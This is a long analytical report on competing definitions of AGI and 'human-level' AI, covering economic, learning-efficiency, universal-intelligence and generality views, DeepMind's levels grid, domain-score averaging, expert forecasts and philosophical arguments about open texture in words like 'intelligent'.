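# Judging claims of human-level AI while the meaning of AGI is unsettled

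## What is claimed when an AI is called human-level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad ability at or above some human standard. People who call an AI system "human-level" usually mean much the same thing. "General" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems, which do one job each, such as playing chess or filtering spam. OpenAI's mission statement centers on AGI, and investors, regulators and researchers all use the term, but they disagree on how broad the ability has to be and which human standard it has to reach.

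As a result, informed people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in a 2026 essay that serious people had announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Four professors at UC San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that AGI is already here, according to a report by Erika Johnson of the university. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia made similar statements. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

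Aguilera Briones (2026) observed in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the two camps often argue from overlapping evidence. Missing information therefore explains little of their disagreement. Toner's explanation is that the differences between definitions used to be harmless. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI is far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

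### Definition, criterion and test

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up definitions, criteria and tests. In this report, a definition is what a word means, a criterion is the set of facts that would show the word applies, and a test is the procedure for checking those facts.

Competent driving, for example, could be roughly defined as the ability to take a car safely through the traffic, weather and road layouts that drivers ordinarily meet, including combinations that no instructor ever showed them. A criterion might be that the driver makes no serious mistake over several months on a fair sample of such roads. Licensing offices can't watch every applicant for months, so they use a test instead, perhaps forty minutes of driving on nearby streets beside an examiner with a marking sheet.

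A driving exam is an imperfect measure of competent driving. A pupil who has rehearsed the local streets may pass without being able to drive anywhere else, and a good driver may fail out of nerves. Neither case changes what competent driving is. The exam works tolerably well because people who can manage those streets can usually manage others. The same would not be true of a machine that had only a stored map of the exam routes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) conceded that the AI systems of their day could pass law and medical exams but were still not fit to practise law or medicine.

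The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), gives a good reason to resist this definition, using randomness as an example. A random sequence is one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people run a finite set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed every test, and it would count as random.

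Four technical terms will recur. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which also enables it to answer questions, translate and write code. An agent is a system that acts step by step towards a goal and receives the result of each action before taking the next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and do during a test.

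The harness can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The same benchmark is a fairly clear example in AI of a definition, a criterion and a test. The foundation behind it, ARC Prize, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The criterion, from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is that the system needs no more moves than people do, on average, across all the private environments, which it has never seen. The test is a particular set of puzzles run with a particular harness. When a model came close to a full score, the foundation said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI",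 as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported. That position is at least coherent, because the foundation does not define AGI as a full score, just as "competent driver" does not mean someone with a perfect mark in the driving exam.

### Where the term came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud discussed the military dangers of molecular manufacturing and of what he called advanced artificial general intelligence. He defined this as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", able to reason with general knowledge and usable almost anywhere that industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious,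 as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

Hardly anyone noticed the term in Gubrud's paper, and it was later reinvented. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) names Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky among the others in that discussion. The group learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

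Goertzel objected to the alternative term "strong AI" for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built existing systems, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "AGI" also recalled the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He wrote that the term was imperfect, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

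The group was clearer about what it wanted to exclude than what it wanted to include. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described "AGI" as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines, which some researchers thought their colleagues had dropped in favour of games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembered the term as a pejorative that implied everyone else's work was frivolous, although some of that narrow work later helped the field advance.

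Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "the human level is an arbitrary point." He and his colleagues expected machines to pass it and keep going. The term AGI has two origins with different emphases. Gubrud emphasized replacing people at work, while Goertzel's circle emphasized breadth, as opposed to Deep Blue's single skill. Both emphases survive in current definitions, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

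### Four families of definition

The best-known definition of AGI is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The idea is close to Gubrud's, and it is attractive because people can test it by observing who does which job and how well. The definition was also tied to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft for some years. It does not address how a system acquired its abilities, or activities that nobody pays for, such as raising one's own children. It also leaves open whether "most" means most occupations, most working hours or most of the wage bill.

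OpenAI's second wording, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A brilliant AI adviser that needed a person to carry out every step would arguably satisfy this wording but not the first. The company has used the term "AGI" less lately. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described its newest statement of principles as more concerned with the present and with questions of power than the charter was.

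ARC Prize calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The argument comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who was then at Google. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system has before it starts, experience is the practice it gets, and generalization difficulty is roughly how much the tasks differ from what it practiced. If two learners have the same background and practice for the same number of hours, the one who ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

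Chess illustrates the reasoning behind this. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also serve for many other tasks. The same inference fails for a machine, because its makers can give it skill at chess through enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore separated the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. For example, a training procedure that produces game-playing networks is the intelligent system, and a network whose training has stopped is a skill program.

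This objection has limited force against the economic definition. The charter's wording is meant to describe a development that would change the economy, and a system could cause that change however it acquired its skills. The objection applies to someone who sees a machine doing one job and concludes that it could learn any other.

Defining intelligence as efficiency of learning leaves out accomplishment, so a quick learner that has learned nothing yet would qualify, while a machine that contained most of human knowledge might not. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use. He did not claim that the everyday notion reduces to his definition, and he allowed that others might be valid elsewhere.

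Which resource to measure is also an open question. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a single number, the count of moves, to represent data, time, computing power and risk. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or spend vast computing power on the simplest query. A count of moves doesn't show how much a system has read or how much computing power it uses. ARC Prize tries to reduce the effect of prior reading by building its tasks only from notions that people have at birth or acquire very early, but it is hard to judge how well that works for a system that has read nearly everything.

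In another formulation, the same foundation said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). A machine that had practiced enough on everything humans find easy could meet this standard without being a fast learner.

Legg, having suggested the name, went on to attempt a mathematical definition of the thing. Legg and Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

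Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that takes the whole record of what has happened so far and returns a next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is one environment. It takes the same record and returns what the agent perceives next, together with a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right.
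- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, provided that the total reward in each never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It represents success at the goal.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
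- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which the two authors call the agent's universal intelligence.

Some weighting of this kind is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. The preference for simple ones comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but anyone marking an intelligence test would call 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that bet on simple patterns to score higher on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The dispute matters because a different weighting could rank the same agents differently.

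The formula ranks systems the way the people who coined "AGI" would have wanted. Deep Blue scores a very high V in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and the machine scores low in all other environments. Legg and Hutter concluded that Deep Blue ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring rewards.

The formula gives a score but doesn't define a human level, though. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score particularly well, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula also ignores how much computation an agent needs. No computer could run AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score. And since no program can calculate K in general, nobody can work out Υ exactly for any system. Legg and Hutter said they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Four years later, Legg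 and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described getting from the definition to a practical test as "not straightforward".

The last family requires no particular level. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas, of Google, and Norvig, of Stanford, argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they "perform competently even on novel tasks they were not trained for". They listed five respects in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of input (text, images, sound), languages, and "instructability", the ability to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by modern standards, but which people recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it for different jobs.

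Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of performance are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This fits the original use of "AGI", which contrasted general systems with narrow ones such as Deep Blue. But it leaves out most of what people now expect from AGI, such as reliability, lasting learning and the ability to see a long project through. The word "competently" also brings back a modest standard of performance without specifying whose. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) published *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, which rejected the claim that AGI had arrived. Toner partly accepts the claim, arguing that ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense when it appeared in 2022, but she concludes that "AGI" stopped being a useful term at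 that point.

### One machine under four definitions

Imagine a language model that writes better software than any programmer alive and can converse in dozens of languages on any subject that people have written about. It learns nothing after its training, so no matter how long it works on a task, it gets no better. It also cannot run a shop. Huxiu described a similar failure in San Francisco, where an AI managing a shop fell behind on the rent, granted leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

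Under the economic definition, the machine is very probably not human-level. Its failure at running shops does not settle the question, because the charter's standard is "most" work and shopkeeping is only one occupation. Someone would have to check the others, and a worker who never improves with practice would do badly in many of them. The charter also gives no guidance on whether the machine would get credit for people's jobs done by programs it wrote.

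The machine does not count as human-level under the learning-efficiency definition. It is what Chollet called a skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the process that produced it. Anyone measuring that process would have to ask how much data it used.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and an AI that excels at software but cannot learn from its rewards would score low. In one of their simplest environments, the agent earns a reward each time it switches between "up" and "down". An agent that cannot learn from its rewards would discover this only by luck. Simple environments like this carry the largest weights, so excelling at software would not make up the loss, because software work is complex and has a tiny weight. Frozen software is not itself a handicap, because the formula treats every agent, including AIXI, as a fixed rule. All that matters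 is whether the agent's actions improve as its record of past rewards grows.

On the generality view the answer is probably yes, since the 2023 models also stopped changing once their training ended. But it depends on how strictly one reads "learns nothing". If the machine cannot even pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, it lacks instructability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave instructability special importance, so their case for calling the machine general becomes much weaker.

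Two people could accept every fact in that description and still disagree about whether the machine is AGI. Aguilera Briones found a similar split over the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only when AGI was defined by performance on tasks. It failed when AGI was defined by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence of machines replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for later systems.

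Choosing one family does not end the disagreement. Aguilera Briones noted that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort each side may use.

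## What "human-level" compares: which people, which tasks, which average

A claim of human-level AI needs to specify the people, the tasks, the permitted help, a standard of reliability and a rule for combining many results into one verdict. Changing any one of these can reverse that verdict.

### Which people

How a system ranks against humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose that five in every hundred adults can program a computer. A system that programs better than the weakest of those five, but worse than the other four, outperforms 96 of the hundred adults but only one of the five programmers.

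In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers the comparison with programmers. He argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. Applied to every field, though, his standard would require a machine to match the typical specialist in each one, which no person has ever done. A good surgeon, for example, is rarely a competent tax lawyer as well.

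Researchers differ on which people to compare machines with. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, choose a "well-educated adult", and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such adults. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A more demanding definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires machines to surpass "the smartest humans" in all cognitive skills.

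A system that matched the median adult in every mental ability would be unusually well-rounded by human standards. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and reasoning, and one milestone they describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do that (a one-in-two chance, ten times over). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but it is still below half.

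### Which tasks, how reliably, and with what help

Most definitions leave out physical work. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score. A system that scored 80% on the cognitive half and 10% on the physical half would get 45% overall, but 80% if only cognition counted.

An average score can hide unreliability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how users often see a model answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Such a model can be very good on average and still hard to use, because nobody knows in advance which answers to check. Long jobs make this worse. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without an error only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and it catches none of them.

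The comparison also depends on what tools each side can use. If a machine can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving the human participants whatever tools the machine will have. The right human baseline may also include modern technology. For a self-driving car, the fair comparison is probably a person driving with today's safety aids, since that is what the machine would replace.

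### DeepMind's grid

The best-known attempt to make these choices explicit is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It arranges AI systems in a grid, with performance in the rows and breadth in the columns. "General" here means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | Example of a general system |
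|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | IBM's Watson | None as of 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | None as of 2023 |
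| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None as of 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None as of 2023 |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so writing in English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, which put them at level 1 overall. A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 placements, so the grid doesn't show where current systems stand.

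The main use of Morris and colleagues' scale is to show that rival definitions of AGI correspond to different levels. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, which the language models of 2023 already met, at level 1, and the economic definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. For many of the others, they consider level 2 the best fit. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI might still agree that it is at level 2.

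The breadth side of the grid is much cruder, with just two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed a graded scale instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their scale has five levels, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Morris and colleagues also left "most tasks" open. They did not propose a list of tasks, and they expected the necessary share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people can't do everything. The grid is therefore good for stating a claim, but nobody can use it to check one without first deciding what to test.

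### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow skills are at the bottom. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

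One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and defined ten domains for machines from the rest. Each domain is worth 10% of the total, and 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people. One test of memory storage is whether the system can recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Another task, which tests adaptation, is to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong".

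| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version gave GPT-5 58%, a figure that still circulates. In August 2026 the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the score still listed only these two models, so the published scores are of little use for judging the systems of late 2026. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a later model, would do better in a suitable harness, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%.

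### Three averages of the same ten numbers

The 57% is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point lost in memory. The minimum counts only the weakest domain, which gives GPT-5 0% because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, usually falls between the two. It is lower when the scores are uneven, but it still takes strengths into account. For GPT-5 it is also 0%, because any product that includes a zero is zero.

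Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean hides failures. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable strictness, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is the score in one domain. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the still harsher harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Fourati averaged the results over the range from −1 to 1. This lowered GPT-5's score from the earlier 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

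The 24% depends heavily on two of Fourati's choices. The first is how to treat the zero score, which would otherwise make the mean zero across half the range of p. He replaced it with one millionth of the human level, which raised GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16%. Recalculating that mean from the ten scores in the table gives about 39% with a floor of one hundredth, 15% with one millionth and 8% with one billionth. The second choice is the range of p. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give roughly 45%.

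In support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that 24% is closer to these scores than 58% is. This is weak evidence, because there is no particular reason for the percentage of puzzles a model solves to match its percentage of human ability.

The results of the strict rules also depend on how the list divides the mind. The 16-ability version of the theory has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues score as two domains. The table below shows the effect of merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally. It also shows Fourati's simulation of memory storage improving from 0% to 30% while nothing else changes.

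| Rule | As published | Storage improves to 30% | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 60% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% | 20% |

Under the geometric mean, redrawing one boundary between domains changes the score as much as giving the machine a working but poor memory. Fourati found a related problem within the domains, where Hendrycks and colleagues had added up sub-scores. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's 70% for reasoning with geometric means, it dropped to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. He takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated, but it could equally be that geometric means give low scores to any list with enough subdivisions.

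None of the three rules quite fits the word "general". The arithmetic mean is too lenient. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with something like amnesia, unable to store memories, could still score 90%, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The minimum is too harsh. A blind mathematician would score 0% for visual processing and therefore 0% overall, although nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly note that a machine may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A better rule would probably require a minimum score on the abilities that everything else depends on, and let strengths in the rest offset weaknesses. Someone would have to decide which abilities those are, because an averaging formula can't determine that.

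The choice of average matters less for deciding whether a system is human-level. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so superhuman mathematics scores no higher than human-level mathematics, and a system can reach 100% only by reaching human level in every domain. Such a system scores 100% under all three rules. Aguilera Briones accordingly reads the definition as requiring human parity across the whole profile, which the systems tested in 2025 did not have. The choice of rule does affect how far below human level a system appears to be, as the scores of 57% and 24% show.

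Averages also work better for people than for machines. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a person's average helps predict their results on tests they haven't taken. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities.

Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. The figure is surely high partly because later models are better at nearly everything. When he compared models from the same period, using four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The last group had only four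 models, so the evidence for a decline is tentative. If the decline is real, an average score is a weaker guide to a newer model's untested abilities than it was to an older one's.

### Do human categories suit a machine?

Fourati's case for strictness relies partly on human psychology, in which limits on working memory and processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning. GPT-5's profile suggests that machines don't follow the same pattern, since it scored 4 out of 10 for working memory and 3 out of 10 for speed but got full marks for mathematics. The speed tests include reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse, and it isn't obvious that a machine needs to do either quickly to be general.

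Memory is the harder case, because machines have substitutes for it. A model can hold a large amount of text in its context window or search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutes "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a missing ability. They argue that rereading everything each time takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues hold that what a system accomplishes matters, not how, so they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They note that the human brain has modules too. Under their approach, a machine that kept good notes and always consulted them would count as having a memory.

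Experiments could settle part of this dispute. If the notes fail on long projects, both sides should give the machine a lower score. If they work, only someone who cares about the mechanism has grounds to object. Burnell and colleagues admit that their approach has an awkward result, since it treats a model as more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

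A list of human faculties can also leave out abilities that machines have. Today's models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some AI systems perceive their surroundings by laser. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will develop others not on their list. Among the abilities that clearly matter, *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) finds that current benchmarks largely fail to measure several, including lifelong learning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A system could therefore seem to have a smooth profile only because nobody had tested its weak areas.

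### Why the definitions came apart

A profile as uneven as GPT-5's is usually called jagged. Jaggedness can widen the gap between the dates when different definitions of AGI are met. If ten abilities all reach the human level during 2026, a definition that requires six of them and a definition that requires all ten are met within months of each other, and hardly anyone has a reason to care which is correct. If instead one ability reaches the human level each year from 2021 to 2030, the first definition is met in 2026 and the second four years later.

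Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, the term pointed in a useful direction. The best systems are now inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar comparison with driving towards the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving Los Angeles doesn't need to know where the region's boundary is. Around Gilroy, at its southern edge, the passengers may start to argue about whether they have arrived, even though they all know exactly where the car is.

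Vagueness alone doesn't make the idea of AGI incoherent, even if informed people can't tell whether AGI has arrived. The Bay Area has a blurred edge, but San Francisco is clearly in it and Los Angeles clearly isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator fails every definition of AGI, and a machine that learned faster than any person and outperformed the best specialists at every kind of work would satisfy nearly all of them. The idea would be incoherent if its requirements contradicted each other, so that no machine could meet them all, but they are compatible.

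The skeptic's better argument is that the comparison with the Bay Area makes AGI seem better defined than it is. The passengers disagree about where one region ends, whereas people who disagree about AGI are often measuring different things, such as the speed of learning, the range of tasks, or the jobs a machine could take over. I think this is right, and it limits how useful the term is now. "AGI is a long way off" was informative in 2005 because it was true by every one of these measures, but "AGI has arrived" is informative only if the speaker says which measure they mean.

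### Two wordings, decades apart

Differences in wording affect experts' forecasts too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

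The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This gap is hard to make sense of, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Earlier surveys found a similar gap. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164. The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation of labor 122 years away, far later than the date for every task.

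Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and doing so may have made automation seem harder. They may also have pictured physical work that people asked about "tasks" did not, or predicted adoption despite instructions not to. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

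These forecasts are now three years old and are more useful as evidence about wording than about dates. Even with the same definition, the form of the question made a large difference. Researchers who named the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a combined forecast of 17 years, while the combined forecast of those who gave probabilities for particular years reached 50% after 34 years.

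## Why the meaning may change once the systems exist

People already mean different things by "AGI". There is also an argument that the word's meaning will change over time, and that the arrival of the machines will be what changes it:

1. People learned to use words such as "intelligent" and "understands" on other people, in whom fluent speech, learning from experience, planning and understanding normally come together.
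2. Some machines have some of these abilities without the others.
3. Because the abilities came together, nobody had to decide which of them the words depended on, and past use doesn't settle it.
4. So anyone who wants to apply the words to these machines, or to withhold them, needs a new decision. It doesn't have to be a vote. A habit that millions of speakers drift into would also count.
5. The people who make that decision will have the machines in front of them, and what the machines are like will influence it.

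Gubrud and Goertzel's circle coined "AGI" for machines, but they explained it by comparison with human minds, so it inherits the problem.

The second premise is the easiest to support. In 2025 GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that no ordinary person has. The third is more doubtful, because people do sometimes have one of these abilities without the other. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody concluded that he had stopped being intelligent. This suggests that being able to form lasting memories isn't strictly necessary for intelligence. But Molaison had spent 27 years learning normally before the operation, and people may have judged him intelligent because of that. Past use therefore gives some guidance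 about the machines, but probably not enough.

### Open texture

In *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted 1968), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the general problem behind the third premise. He imagined a man who says there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because they defined the word only well enough to tell cats from the other things they met.

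Waismann called this feature of words "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define it more exactly in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people know in advance where the doubtful cases will be, so they can settle them with a rule, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't write such a rule beforehand for open texture because they don't know where the doubtful cases will be. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticises Waismann for treating open texture as merely possible vagueness, and for confusing what words mean with what speakers can know. Neither criticism defeats the argument about AI, which needs only one gap in a few particular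 words, whereas Waismann claimed that most words for things in the world have gaps.

The word "mother" is a closer parallel than the giant cat. Shapiro and Roberts take this example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child, and she usually raised it too. Once doctors could transfer an embryo from one woman to another, the first two roles could belong to different people. Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which woman is the "real" mother, because the word was never adapted to that question.

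According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers in such a situation can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". "AGI" seems to be acquiring several senses without anyone choosing this.

### Wilson's islanders

Speakers may not notice that they are making a decision. Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) adapts an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson's 1982 paper "Predicate Meets Property". On an isolated island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe, equally firmly, that all aves are living things and that only aves can fly.

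An islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane in the sky. It flies, so he calls it an "ave", a word he has only ever used for birds. When it lands and he finds that it is a machine, he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he had first seen the plane parked on the ground, he would have said it wasn't an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that things other than aves can fly. In both cases Edwin thinks he is using the word as he always has, but it ends up meaning flying things in the first case and birds in the second, only because of where the plane was when he first saw it.

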